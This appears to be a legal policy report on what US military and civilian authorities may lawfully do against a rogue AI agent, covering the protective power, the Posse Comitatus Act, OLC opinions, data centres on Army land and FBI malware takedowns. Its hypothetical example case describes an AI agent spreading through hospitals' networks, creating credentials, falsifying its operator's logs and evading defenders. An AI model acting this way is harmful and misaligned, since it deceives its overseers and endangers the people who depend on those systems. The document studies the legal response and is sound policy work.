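If no statute fits an AI emergency, a president's lawyers may rely on the protective power, as the government did in Los Angeles and Chicago. The Constitution doesn't mention this power, so government lawyers infer it from the president's duty to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed" and from a government's natural right to defend itself.

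### Two old cases and a series of memos

In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court ruled that the president hadn't needed a statute to assign a bodyguard to Justice Stephen Field. The bodyguard, a deputy marshal named David Neagle, had shot and killed David Terry when Terry attacked Field in California. The state held Neagle for murder, but the Court freed him. It also suggested that troops could keep the mail moving without a statute.

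The language Fishman cites about using the army comes from *In re Debs* (1895), which arose from a railway strike that President Cleveland had sent troops to break. But the justices were reviewing the jailing of a union leader who had defied an injunction, and Neagle was a marshal, so neither case decided whether soldiers could act without a statute. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Can President Trump Use the Military to Protect ICE Personnel from Attack* reads both cases as clearly recognising a protective power. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what soldiers may do under that power.

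Most of the detail on this question comes from the Office of Legal Counsel. In October 1967, it advised the Army that troops could protect the Pentagon from anti-war demonstrators if civil authorities couldn't. Two years later William Rehnquist, who then ran the office and later became Chief Justice, wrote that the Posse Comitatus Act seemed to forbid using the Army to guard foreign embassies. The Army's general counsel asked him to reconsider.

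In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Use Troops to Protect Federal Functions* (1970), Rehnquist conceded that his earlier memo had been "hastily written". He now concluded that protecting embassies was a federal function and that troops could do it when normal measures weren't enough. They couldn't take over routine police work, such as protection against burglary. The Army's lawyer had proposed a similar limit, and Just Security's *The "Unwilling or Unable" Test for Sending U.S. Military to American Streets* finds one in the 1967 memo too.

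The following year, protesters planned to block Washington's roads and keep federal employees from getting to work. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Use Troops to Prevent Interference With Federal Employees* (1971), Rehnquist advised that troops could keep the roads open. The president wouldn't need to issue a proclamation, because he would be relying on the Constitution, not the Insurrection Act.

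The office refused to go further in 1972, when officials asked whether troops could do the jobs of striking dockworkers. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Use of Federal Forces to Perform the Functions of the Pacific Coast* (1972) found "no tenable legal basis" for using them this way, and distinguished private-industry disputes from those involving federal employees. A dock strike holds up a great deal of commerce, so economic harm evidently wasn't enough to let soldiers take over private work.

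Most of the victims in the example case are probably private too. An agent that disabled a veterans' hospital or the system that pays Medicare claims would be obstructing a federal function. That would be much harder to argue about a private hospital's scheduling software, though lawyers might try because nearly every large industry receives federal money or is federally regulated. Panellists in Brookings' *Domestic deployments after Trump v. Illinois* thought the administration had already stretched the term federal "function" well beyond its established meaning.

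### The objection about express authority

Vladeck points out in *The Posse Comitatus Act Meets the President's "Protective Power"* that the Act requires express authority, while the protective power is at best implied. In 1981, a House committee reporting on the bill that contained what is now section 275 wrote, "The statute permits constitutional exceptions. However, there are none."

Rehnquist argued from history that Congress in 1878 wanted to stop marshals and other minor officials from summoning soldiers, and didn't mean to limit the president's power to protect federal functions. This view has some support in the debates but much less in the text, because the Act applies to "whoever" uses the troops and has no exemption for presidents.

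Vladeck considers three ways to reconcile the president's protective power with the Posse Comitatus Act. The power might override the Act, a reading he rejects. It might never include law enforcement, so soldiers could shield a building but not arrest anyone. Or it might include only the law enforcement that protection requires. Under the second reading, Neagle could lawfully have shot Terry but not handcuffed him, which would be strange.

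The last approach seems the most workable. Under it, soldiers guarding a federal computing facility could hold someone who had just cut through the fence, but they couldn't search the town for that person's accomplices. The Supreme Court hasn't chosen among the three approaches. In *Trump v. Illinois*, it noted the tension in the government's position but didn't decide how far the power extends.

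### Repelling an attack

A president also has the power to repel an armed attack. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), which upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the Supreme Court wrote that a president must resist an invasion by force without waiting for Congress. Soldiers fighting an invader aren't executing the laws, so the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't restrict them.

In the first days after an AI agent of unknown origin breaks into a network, the protective power is easier to use than the power to repel attacks, but only for federal systems. The protective power depends mainly on what is under threat, and officials usually know what the agent has reached long before they know who sent it. To use the power to repel, they need to know who is attacking and how violently.

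The Hugging Face intruder had taken data from a private company and caused no physical destruction, so neither power would have applied based on what responders knew at the time. If the same agent had entered an Air Force network, troops could have defended that network regardless of who was responsible. The president would have needed either evidence that a foreign state or armed group was responsible, or damage comparable to that of a bombing, to claim the power to repel an attack.

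If an AI agent opened a dam and killed hundreds of people, the president would probably treat it as an attack first and look for who was responsible afterwards, and a judge would be very unlikely to interfere that night. But if the cause turned out to be an American company's failed test, the threat would no longer come from an enemy, and searching the company's offices would be an ordinary criminal investigation. No court has decided whether software acting on its own can commit an armed attack, or how sure a president must be before treating an incident as one.

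Government lawyers have taken this argument too far before. Six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority for Use of Military Force to Combat Terrorist Activities* (2001) concluded that the president could use the armed forces against terrorists inside the United States and that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, generally wouldn't apply. The office's *October 23, 2001 OLC Opinion Addressing the Domestic Use of Military Force* (2008) warned against relying on that opinion and listed the Fourth Amendment conclusion among the opinion's wrong or highly doubtful claims. An official who called a rogue AI agent an "attack" to search servers without a warrant would be using an argument the office has largely abandoned.

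### When a commander can't reach the president

Defense Department Instruction 3025.21 gives military commanders a related power, known as emergency authority. Unlike immediate response authority, it allows troops to search, seize and arrest.

A commander may act temporarily without the president's authorization only if local authorities can't control a large-scale, unexpected civil disturbance and extraordinary circumstances make it impossible to get that authorization first. In addition, either the action must be needed to prevent significant loss of life or wanton destruction of property and to restore public order, or civil authorities must be unable or unwilling to adequately protect federal property or functions.

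A civil disturbance ordinarily means a riot or similar unrest, so this authority wouldn't let a commander search for an AI agent in a hospital's billing system. It might apply if the agent had caused a blackout and a crowd was breaking into a federal building. The commander must also be unable to get the president's authorization first. That is rare now that presidents are so easy to reach, but it could happen if an AI system disabled communications across a region.

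A department can't make its own exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act, so a commander who used emergency authority to arrest looters would rely on the same disputed constitutional power as the president, and would probably have less legal advice.

### The August 2026 opinion

On 14 August 2026, the executive branch adopted a broader view of what soldiers may do near military land. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests* (2026) concluded that soldiers could follow trespassers who left a "national defense area" and arrest them just outside its boundary. Since April 2025, the executive branch had created six of these areas by placing stretches of federal land along the Mexican border under military control. Each is run by an existing base. Troops have arrested hundreds of people for trespassing in them, but some trespassers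 got out before soldiers could catch them, and the department's general counsel asked whether soldiers could pursue them.

The opinion relies partly on the military-purpose doctrine. Courts have long accepted that a base commander may keep order on base, including by arresting civilians. The office reasoned that catching a trespasser just past the boundary serves the same purpose. It cited *Applewhite* (1993), in which Air Force investigators detained an airman's civilian wife during an off-base drug sting, and *Chon* (2000), in which naval investigators worked off base to recover stolen trucks and copper wire.

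The opinion's other ground is section 2672 of Title 10, enacted in 2015, which requires the Secretary of Defense to protect buildings, grounds and property under the department's "jurisdiction, custody, or control". The Secretary may designate soldiers or civilian employees to enforce federal law for that purpose and make arrests. The Secretary must first find that they need these powers, would be less effective without them and can get suitable training. The Attorney General must approve guidelines, and the military can't hold anyone arrested under the section in its own jails. The opinion acknowledges that no court has interpreted the section.

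The office assumed that soldiers would be in the "immediate vicinity" of the area and would have good grounds for an arrest. It gave no opinion on arrests made long afterwards or far away, and it accepted that the Fourth Amendment still applies. But it rejected the argument that soldiers need a specific military reason to protect a given piece of land. In its view, they may protect even empty desert, partly because a spy or terrorist could use it to watch American forces.

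Mirasola (2026), in *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act*, disputes both grounds. Section 2672 mentions only civilian employees when it refers to work outside military property. OLC replied that the section restricts where soldiers can be stationed but doesn't forbid a short chase across the boundary, such as after a fleeing arsonist. Mirasola answers that the Posse Comitatus Act requires express permission, not just the absence of a prohibition.

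He also distinguishes the cases, none of which approved a standing practice of soldiers chasing civilians off base. The naval investigators in *Chon* were mostly civilians working with the FBI, and the sting in *Applewhite* targeted an airman. He adds that the opinion ignored the three Wounded Knee tests, all of which the office had traditionally applied.

Mirasola has the better argument about the statute. A judge might still allow a brief chase under the military-purpose doctrine, because a guard who had to stop at the fence could hardly protect anything. Mirasola's wider concern is harder to answer. If the government can treat every trespass on military-controlled land as a military matter, it can turn police work into a military mission by putting more land under military control.

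### Data centres on Army land

What counts as military property will soon matter for compute. In November 2026, the Army invited companies to lease unused land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, for power plants and data centres. The leases would run for 25 years, and bids are due by 18 January 2027, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The Army wants backup electricity, so it will consider a power plant alone but not a data centre alone. The plant must restore the base's power within an hour of a grid failure and sustain it for 14 days.

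The Army prefers physically isolated data centres built for Top Secret work, followed by very large ones for AI and other heavy computing, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). In March it had already chosen companies to negotiate for sites at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). Fort Bliss is also one of the bases that run the national defense areas.

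The table gives the likeliest answers for a president who hasn't invoked the Insurrection Act. No court has ruled on any of these arrangements.

| Data centre | May troops guard it? | May they keep people out? | May they detain intruders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, on leased base land | Probably | Trespassers, yes; the company's staff, only if the lease allows it | Probably, until civilian police take over |
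| Off base, under a military contract | The military's own equipment, yes; the rest only if civil authorities can't protect it | Mostly a matter for the owner | Perhaps, if they threaten military equipment |
| Off base, with no military link | Only if a federal function or federal personnel are in danger | No, with the same exception | No, with the same exception |

For a private centre on a base, much depends on whether the Army still controls the land after leasing it to a company. In an earlier round of bidding, the U.S. Army's *Enhanced Use Lease for Commercial Data Centers* provided that the company would own and operate the centre and obey state and local law. Bidders also had to submit their own security plans, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. The U.S. Air Force has a similar leasing programme and would like to "move the fence"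 so that staff can reach the building without passing through base security, according to its *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*

A defence lawyer could argue that land outside the new fence, in a company's possession, is no longer under military control. The government could cite *United States v. Apel* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the law against trespassing on bases reaches as far as the commander's area of responsibility. It could also cite the August opinion, which declines to separate the military parts of a base from the rest. The government would probably win on the land, but that would not settle the status of the servers, which belong to the company or its customers.

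Soldiers could therefore stop a saboteur at the fence and, if the August opinion is right, chase one a short way down the public road. The company's engineers aren't trespassers while the lease lets them in. Some military leases reserve the power to restrict access for security reasons, as a sample clause in Law Insider's *Installation Security* shows. Such a clause might allow a commander to lock out engineers who were helping a rogue agent. If the lease has no such clause, the company could sue for breach over the lockout.

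These powers were designed for people who physically enter a place. An AI agent running on a rented server hasn't done that, and anyone directing it from another state isn't in the "immediate vicinity". The commander would have a stronger case if the agent reached the power plant's controls, because the base would depend on that plant in a blackout. Protecting that power supply would serve a military purpose, but it wouldn't automatically allow soldiers to take over the data centre next door.

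The government has dealt with private facilities on bases before. The legal database Counsel Stack lists a September 1977 Office of Legal Counsel opinion on law enforcement by Marines at the San Onofre nuclear plant, which a private utility ran on land at a Marine base in California. That opinion would be a good starting point for Army lawyers drafting rules for the new data centres.

An off-base data centre with a military contract takes on duties to the government that typically include security controls, incident reporting and audits, according to Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*. Those duties bind the company and give soldiers no power over a passer-by. If the military owned a locked room of servers inside the centre, section 2672 would probably cover it. It's doubtful that the section would cover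 a commercial cloud in which military files move among the same machines as everyone else's. The protective power might fill the gap, since military computing is a federal function, but under the office's conditions the civil authorities would first have to be unable or unwilling to protect it.

A private data centre on base land might also run computing for the military, which would strengthen the case for guarding it. The Army prefers payment in kind to rent, and CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* reports that such payment could include access to computing.

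The data centre in the example case has no link to the military. Someone who breaks into it is a burglar, and burglary was Rehnquist's example of a job for the police. If FBI agents inside came under attack, troops could claim to be protecting federal personnel, which would reopen the dispute from Los Angeles. The president couldn't avoid these limits just by declaring the building a national defense area. The government made all six existing areas from land it already owned or controlled, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property, limits the creation of new ones.

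## Would defending civilian networks break the law?

In the example case, hospitals and utilities would probably want help with their networks well before anyone considered sending soldiers to the data centre. Whether Cyber Command could lawfully help would depend mainly on what its specialists did and whose machines they accessed. Under federal policy, they would support civilian agencies.

### Who leads the response

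In July 2016 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which sets out how the government responds to cyber incidents. It followed attacks such as the breaches of the Office of Personnel Management and the Democratic National Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 41*.

The White House directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) names a lead agency for each part of incident response. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, leads threat response, which means investigating the incident, collecting evidence, and identifying and disrupting whoever is responsible. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping victims protect their systems, fix vulnerabilities and recover. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

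These roles apply to a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy, or public health and safety. An incident involving an agent inside hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, would easily qualify.

The Defense Department does not lead this work on civilian networks. It looks after defence contractors as a sector, much as the Department of Health and Human Services looks after hospitals. It can join the group that coordinates a response, but each agency normally keeps control of its own people and equipment. The directive leaves every agency's legal powers unchanged, so joining the group wouldn't let Cyber Command do anything that the Posse Comitatus Act forbids.

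PPD-41 was still the basis of federal planning in January 2025, when CISA (2025), the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, published a draft update of the national cyber incident response plan. It's less clear whether the Trump administration has amended it since. A new national cyber strategy replaced the 2023 one in March 2026, according to CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*. In June, President Trump signed a policy that made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for national security systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). That policy covers the government's own sensitive systems, not hospitals. Officials can reasonably plan around the roles PPD-41 set in 2016, but they should check for later orders, some of which may be classified.

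Asset response is much less legally risky for the military than threat response, because it resembles the work of a private security company, whereas a lot of threat response is police work. But some tasks could count as either. PPD-41 lists action "to mitigate the immediate threat" under threat response, and deleting an AI agent from a hospital's server would do that while also helping the hospital recover.

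### How the military gets involved

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3025.18* (2010), military help normally begins with a written request from a civilian agency that promises to repay the cost. The president or the Secretary of Defense can also authorise help directly. *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022), a guide for military lawyers, lists what officials then consider: the cost of the help, its legality, whether it is in the department's interest, the risk to the department's forces, the effect on readiness, and whether anyone might use lethal force.

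The department added specific rules for cyber incidents in 2017. They allow help on site or remotely, and they give special weight to any effect on the military's own networks. A request must include two things in writing:

- an acknowledgement by the organisation receiving help that some of it may come from the Defense Department, through the lead civilian agency
- permission for the department to access the relevant systems, such as particular servers, databases and internet addresses

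The permission requirement rules out the secret visit to a hospital network described earlier, at least under this procedure. Getting permission from a few hundred victims would also take time, especially as nobody has a complete list of them.

Immediate response authority is narrower for cyber help than for other emergencies. A commander can send medics when a local civil authority asks, but under the 2017 rules can send network specialists only when the federal agency leading the asset or threat response asks. A hospital would therefore have to go through Homeland Security or the FBI instead of calling the nearest base.

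Davis and Biller note that the 2017 rules were interim and due to expire in June 2021, while the department turned them into a permanent policy. A commander would need to confirm which rules now apply. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that military documents were inconsistent about which command would be primarily responsible for helping civilians in a cyber incident.

Executive Gov reported that Homeland Security was training 50 Cyber Command personnel in incident response under a request of this kind. A Homeland Security official warned that the department would lose skilled help if those personnel didn't get hands-on experience.

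A Guard cyber unit on state active duty might not be able to use all of its tools. Davis and Biller warn that some equipment and programs may be reserved for federal systems. Guard members in this status also can't use military systems or techniques classified above Secret. Title 32 status may therefore be more useful, and the 2017 rules expressly allow it for this work.

### Does section 394 authorise operations at home?

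Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, looks like the obvious source of a broader power. It requires the Secretary of Defense to prepare for cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them "to defend the United States and its allies", including in response to malicious activity by a foreign power against the country or a US person.

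That wording doesn't require the operations to take place abroad. It also isn't limited to foreign attackers, because the reference to a foreign power follows the word "including". A government lawyer could therefore argue that removing a dangerous agent from American hospitals defends the United States, whoever built the agent.

That argument only partly helps the government, because section 394 is very unlikely to be an express exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. The phrase "when appropriately authorized" implies that permission must come from somewhere else, and the section later states that nothing in it authorises specific operations. It also doesn't mention searches, seizures, law enforcement or the Act itself. Congress was much clearer in the nuclear statute, which overrides the Act by name.

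Two related laws also suggest that section 394 does not let the military work inside American networks. A 2018 law on cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran and a 2022 law on foreign campaigns against the government or critical infrastructure both let the president authorise Cyber Command to act in "foreign cyberspace". It would be odd for Congress to confine the defence of power grids and hospitals to foreign networks if it thought section 394 already allowed work inside American ones. A lawyer could reply that Congress evidently knew how to write a geographic limit and left it out of section 394.

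A 2023 law comes closer to allowing operations against criminals at home. It lets the Secretary conduct "detection, monitoring, and other operations in cyberspace" against Mexican criminal organisations whose smuggling or other illegal activities cross the southern border. It doesn't use the phrase "foreign cyberspace", so it might support some operations on American networks, though it doesn't mention the Posse Comitatus Act. The agent in the example case isn't a Mexican criminal organisation, so the law wouldn't apply to it.

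Section 394 could still matter under the military-purpose doctrine. If Congress has made cyber defence of the country a military task, the government can argue that soldiers performing it aren't executing the laws and need no exception. This argument is persuasive when a foreign military is attacking. Without a foreign attacker, it is too broad. Almost any serious hacking crime harms someone in the United States, so if stopping that harm always counted as national defence, soldiers could investigate almost any such crime.

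The section does provide some oversight by requiring the Secretary to brief the congressional defence committees every quarter on military cyber operations, including clandestine ones. Congress might therefore learn about an operation inside a hospital network even if the hospital never did.

### Five tasks in the example case

The answers below assume that regular or federalised troops do the work, no foreign attacker is involved, and the president hasn't invoked the Insurrection Act. No court has ruled on any of these tasks in an AI incident.

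| Task | Would it break the Posse Comitatus Act? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding military networks | No | Very high |
| Advising a hospital that consents | No | High |
| Removing the agent from the hospital's systems with its consent | Probably not | Fairly high |
| Blocking the agent's traffic at an internet provider | Probably not if the provider chooses to block it; probably yes if troops impose the block | Low |
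| Disabling a private server without consent | Yes | High |

The Department of Defense clearly serves a military purpose when it defends its own systems. In 2025 it renamed the headquarters responsible for this work the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command. Its rules also extend some network protections to commercial cloud services, cleared contractors and connected partners, often through contracts.

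The legal difficulty starts when troops trace an intrusion by the agent back to a private American computer. In *Cyberspace and Posse Comitatus*, Air Force major Hosler (2010) interpreted the Act as requiring the military to stop there and hand the investigation to civilian agencies. That seems right if the next step is entering the computer, but troops could still block its traffic at the edge of the military network.

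**Advising a hospital that consents.** Cyber Command specialists could tell the hospital's staff which accounts to close, how to recognize the agent's activity and how to restore systems in a safe order. The staff would decide what to do. The specialists wouldn't search for a suspect or make the hospital obey, so this should pass all three Wounded Knee tests unless they also became deeply involved in the FBI's investigation.

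**Removing the agent with consent.** A hospital may delete unwanted software from its own machines or hire someone else to do it. Soldiers who do the same job at the hospital's request aren't using compulsory power over it or doing something that only the police can do.

Consent doesn't waive the Act, though, because the Act limits how the government uses its army. A hospital can't authorize soldiers to conduct a criminal investigation on its premises. Federal agents in Los Angeles wanted the troops there, and Breyer still found a violation. The hospital's consent still matters because it removes the compulsion and makes the work look like repair.

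The team would also have to keep to that work. If it copied the agent's files because prosecutors wanted them, it would be collecting evidence. It would be safer for the hospital's staff or the FBI to preserve a copy before the soldiers deleted anything. The hospital's permission wouldn't cover a billing company's server, even if the agent moved freely between the two systems.

It is probably lawful for Cyber Command to give an internet provider a list of the addresses the agent uses and for the provider to block them, even though some innocent customers may lose service. The military has shared information, and the provider has managed its own network. The result is less certain if soldiers run the filter themselves with the provider's permission, because the customers whose traffic stops may not have agreed, which puts them in much the same position as drivers at a military roadblock.

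If the provider refused and soldiers imposed the block anyway, they would probably fail the *McArthur* test because they would be forcing a private company to act and regulating what its customers could send. Confidence in this conclusion is low because judges have developed the tests mostly around people and places, and it is unclear whether they would treat a blocked connection like a blocked road.

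Remotely shutting down a private server without the owner's consent deprives the owner of its use, much as carrying it away would. Section 275 requires regulations against direct military participation in a seizure, and the shutdown would plainly subject the owner to compulsory power. If the aim were to stop a computer crime, the shutdown would almost certainly count as executing the laws unless an exception applied.

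The government could call the shutdown national defence, but little in the example case supports that claim, because the agent has an American owner and no known foreign backer. If the server were attacking a federal system at that moment, the government could also claim the protective power, which would make the legal question closer.

Officials should therefore try hard to find someone who can consent. In the example case, the firm that runs the agent is also its victim. Once investigators showed the firm that its logs were false, the firm could let them close its rented servers and the accounts the agent had opened under its name. That would make the hardest of the five tasks much closer to removal with consent. It wouldn't work for a server belonging to an unrelated party, or if the firm trusted its logs and refused.

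### Are there few barriers left?

Healey and Rosenzweig (2025), in *Coming Soon?*, were much more pessimistic about the law's ability to restrain domestic cyber operations. They argued in June 2025 that if a president could deploy combat troops inside the country to deal with an "invasion" or "insurrection", there were "few barriers" to having Cyber Command spy on or disrupt domestic networks. The Pentagon had already confirmed that it was using offensive cyber operations against traffickers and smugglers at the southern border. They thought extending those operations to networks on the American side wouldn't be a major legal or operational step.

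They described five possibilities, some of which the Posse Comitatus Act barely restricts. A president could have cyber forces monitor government networks for signs of opposition. That would raise serious free-speech questions, but the government has broad powers to monitor its own systems. Governors could also use their Guard cyber units against smuggling networks, perhaps under White House pressure. The Act generally wouldn't apply as long as the governors were actually in command.

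The argument is weaker where it relies on Cyber Command's regular teams. Healey and Rosenzweig suggested that these teams could bypass the Act by using warfighting authority under Title 10. But troops serving under Title 10 are the ones the Act restricts. Calling a smuggling network part of an invasion doesn't create an express exception to the Act. A court would still have to decide whether the teams were fighting an enemy or doing police work.

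They also suggested that the government might claim wider powers within 100 miles of the border, where about two-thirds of Americans live. The special search powers there relax some Fourth Amendment limits for border enforcement, but they don't authorize soldiers to conduct the searches, so the Posse Comitatus Act still applies.

The last possibility they considered was an operation against protesters or political opponents under the Insurrection Act. The Posse Comitatus Act wouldn't prohibit it if the president's invocation were valid.

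Five months later, Healey and Rosenzweig (2025) narrowed their legal claim in *Cyber Operations on Domestic Networks Redux*. They accepted that the Posse Comitatus Act likely still limits cyber operations by regular forces, unless the president invokes the Insurrection Act. They knew of no case in which a president had federalised a state's Guard cyber operators. A month after that article, the Supreme Court's ruling in the Illinois case made it harder to federalise such a unit without invoking the Insurrection Act.

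Healey and Rosenzweig's practical warning holds up better than their original legal one. Few people would notice an unlawful cyber operation, and commanders might expect to lose their jobs if they waited for a court. They pointed to the firing of General Timothy Haugh, the head of Cyber Command, apparently for insufficient loyalty. They also expected the administration to act first and argue about the law afterwards. The law sets substantial barriers, but they depend on someone with the information and courage to enforce them.

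In their second article, they placed more hope in technology companies. Microsoft restricted some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in 2025 after reports that the unit was using them to track Palestinians' phone calls. Cloud companies could similarly withdraw services from unlawful domestic operations, and security companies could report American military intrusions as they report foreign ones. A company might hesitate to do so during an AI emergency, because exposing the operation could also help the agent escape.

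### The cost of stopping at the border of a network

Hosler made the opposite complaint in his 2010 paper, that the Act protected civilians too rigidly. Attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers without the owners' knowledge. He pointed to the 2007 attack on Estonia, in which hijacked machines around the world overwhelmed the country's systems. If a similar attack hit an American base through American computers, the military would have to stop its pursuit at machines that were only relays, while the attack continued.

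He wanted a standing permission modeled on the president's powers under the Insurrection Act. It would let troops follow an attacker through private American machines and mark them for civilian investigators to examine later. He conceded that asking the president each time would be too slow.

An AI agent using hundreds of stolen accounts makes his complaint more serious than it was in 2010, because the agent could change its route faster than officials could hand over each trail. But his proposal would let soldiers enter victims' computers without first getting approval from a judge or the owner. Only Congress could make that authority permanent, and it would be hard to limit to attacks on the military. Civilian investigators have a less drastic option.

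### How the FBI removes software under a warrant

The FBI can do some things the military can't. With a court warrant, it can delete malware from private computers without asking their owners first. Since December 2016, the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure have allowed a judge to issue a single warrant covering hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so investigators don't have to go to a judge in each one.

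In April 2021, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used this approach on hundreds of American servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program. Hackers had installed web shells, small pieces of code that gave them continuing access to the servers. With a federal court's permission, the FBI copied the web shells as evidence and sent each one a command that made the server delete it. The FBI didn't fix the underlying vulnerability or look for other malicious software, which left both tasks to the servers' owners.

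A larger operation, which ended in January 2025, targeted PlugX, spying software that the Justice Department attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese government. French police and a French security company had found a command that made one version of it delete itself. The FBI tested the command, obtained nine warrants beginning in August 2024, and removed the software from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Internet providers then helped notify the owners.

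These operations reached more machines than the few hundred organisations in the example case, but both sent simple commands to software that couldn't block them. The agent in the example case creates new credentials and adapts to what defenders do, so probably no single command would delete it. Investigators would have to close many accounts at nearly the same time, including some that looked legitimate. They might need several warrants as they found more victims.

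Finding the agent and testing a safe way to remove it would probably take longer than getting a warrant. Federal rules let judges approve warrants by telephone. The PlugX operation took months, but that doesn't show how fast a judge could act in an emergency.

Cyber Command could lend the FBI equipment and advice under the support statutes, but a warrant wouldn't let soldiers run the operation. A judge's approval of a search or seizure can satisfy the Fourth Amendment, but it can't create an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act.

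The Trump administration has also been building a civilian route that uses private companies. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 created a programme, run by the Justice Department and Homeland Security, in which approved companies can spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups online. The programme's leaders can't approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Each company must put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the rules, according to *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026).

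The programme wouldn't cover the agent in the example case, because no foreign group controls it. Even when the target is foreign, the memorandum requires procedures to ensure that any activity directed at a US person gets any judicial or other approval required by law. Clarke and colleagues asked whether the companies would count as government agents, which would make the Fourth Amendment apply to them. The administration had 60 days to write the detailed procedures, so that question and several others about the companies' legal powers were left for October.

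## Would collecting data break the law?

Before anyone can remove the agent in the example case, someone has to find every system it has reached. Military analysts could help with the search. But in *United States v. Dreyer*, the military broke the rules just by looking, so officials could be wrong to assume that looking for an AI agent is legally safer than deleting it.

### The scan of Washington State

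In late 2010 Steve Logan, a civilian special agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) working from Georgia, began searching online for people who shared child abuse images. In 2011 NCIS colleagues in Washington State asked him to check computers there.

Logan used RoundUp, a program built for a police task force. It searches file-sharing networks for known illegal files by comparing hash values, short codes that identify a file and change only if someone alters it. He ran it on Gnutella, a network whose users open folders to strangers, and set it to cover the whole state. The program could narrow a search only by location, so it couldn't pick out computers that belonged to sailors.

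RoundUp found a computer offering several of the files. Logan downloaded three and asked for a subpoena to identify the owner, writing that the area had enough military personnel to make a military suspect likely. The FBI sent the subpoena to Comcast, the internet provider, which named Michael Dreyer of Algona, Washington. Logan then learned that Dreyer had no current military link. He sent his report to the NCIS office in Washington, which gave it to the local police. They got a warrant and searched Dreyer's home. A federal jury later convicted him, and he received an 18-year sentence.

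In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Dreyer* (2014), all three judges on the first panel agreed that Logan had broken the rules. He had started the investigation himself, and the police did little more than confirm Dreyer's address before asking for a warrant. When 11 judges reheard the case, eight joined an opinion reaching the same conclusion. Logan had testified that he was conducting an "investigation", which he called active, and not "surveillance", which he described as watching. This distinction didn't help him, because the rules also barred the military from acting as investigators for the police.

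The government argued that Logan had a military purpose because military law forbids service members to share such images. But he had searched far beyond the military. RoundUp placed Dreyer's computer near the city of Federal Way, where about 0.4% of adults served in the armed forces, the same share as nationwide. The 2014 judges wrote that, on the government's theory, NCIS could stop suspected drunk drivers in downtown Seattle in case one of them was a sailor.

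In *United States v. Michael Dreyer* (2015), the Ninth Circuit accepted that opening files Dreyer had offered to anyone who wanted them isn't a search under the Fourth Amendment, but it still found a violation of the limits on military involvement in law enforcement. Data can therefore be open to the public and still be off limits to a military investigator looking for civilian criminals.

Two of the 11 judges thought Logan had done nothing wrong. Judge Barry Silverman compared him to a shore patrol that enters a public bar to look for misbehaving sailors, sees a civilian commit a crime and calls the police. The comparison would be stronger if Logan had searched only where sailors were likely to be, but he had testified that he routinely monitored every computer in an area.

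The judges found a breach of the restrictions that section 275 requires, not of the Posse Comitatus Act itself, which didn't yet name the Navy. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld warned in 2014 that this made the Navy the obvious branch to use for policing civilians, because its personnel didn't risk prison. Congress added the Navy to the Act in 2021, so a wilful repeat of Logan's scan could now be a crime.

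### Why prosecutors could use the evidence

Two of the three judges in 2014 wanted the evidence excluded. At least three NCIS agents had been running such searches, and the government insisted they were lawful. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain dissented on this point because he thought a handful of agents didn't show a widespread problem. He also thought freeing a man whose guilt was so clear would do too much harm.

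The larger court let prosecutors use the evidence. Courts exclude evidence mainly to deter future violations, and the majority believed that NCIS had misunderstood the law rather than defied it. NCIS headquarters had approved the operation, and the formal regulations on military help to the police had lapsed from 1993 to 2013, although the department's internal policies remained in force. Government lawyers also told the judges that the military was already changing its practices, and the majority gave it the chance to do so, even though Logan had testified that nobody restricted his work after the 2014 ruling.

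Judge Marsha Berzon, who had written the 2014 opinion, accepted this outcome but warned that courts should exclude the evidence if the same thing happened again. Judge John Owens, joined by two colleagues, would never exclude evidence for this kind of violation, because Congress had chosen criminal penalties instead. Cyber Command would find it harder than NCIS did to claim it was confused about the rules, because it has the *Dreyer* ruling and the 2013 regulations to guide it.

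### When the military may share what it knows

Section 271 lets the military pass information to the police only if the military collected it "during the normal course of military training or operations". The 2014 opinion in *Dreyer* treated this permission as irrelevant because Logan's investigation was itself unlawful. A military lawyer therefore has to check how the unit got the information before considering whether the unit may share it.

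Commanders have some discretion, because section 271 requires planners to consider the needs of the police. A unit that already records traffic on its own network could keep the records in a format the FBI can use. But if the FBI wanted a new sensor at a civilian hospital, the unit couldn't rely on section 271 to install it.

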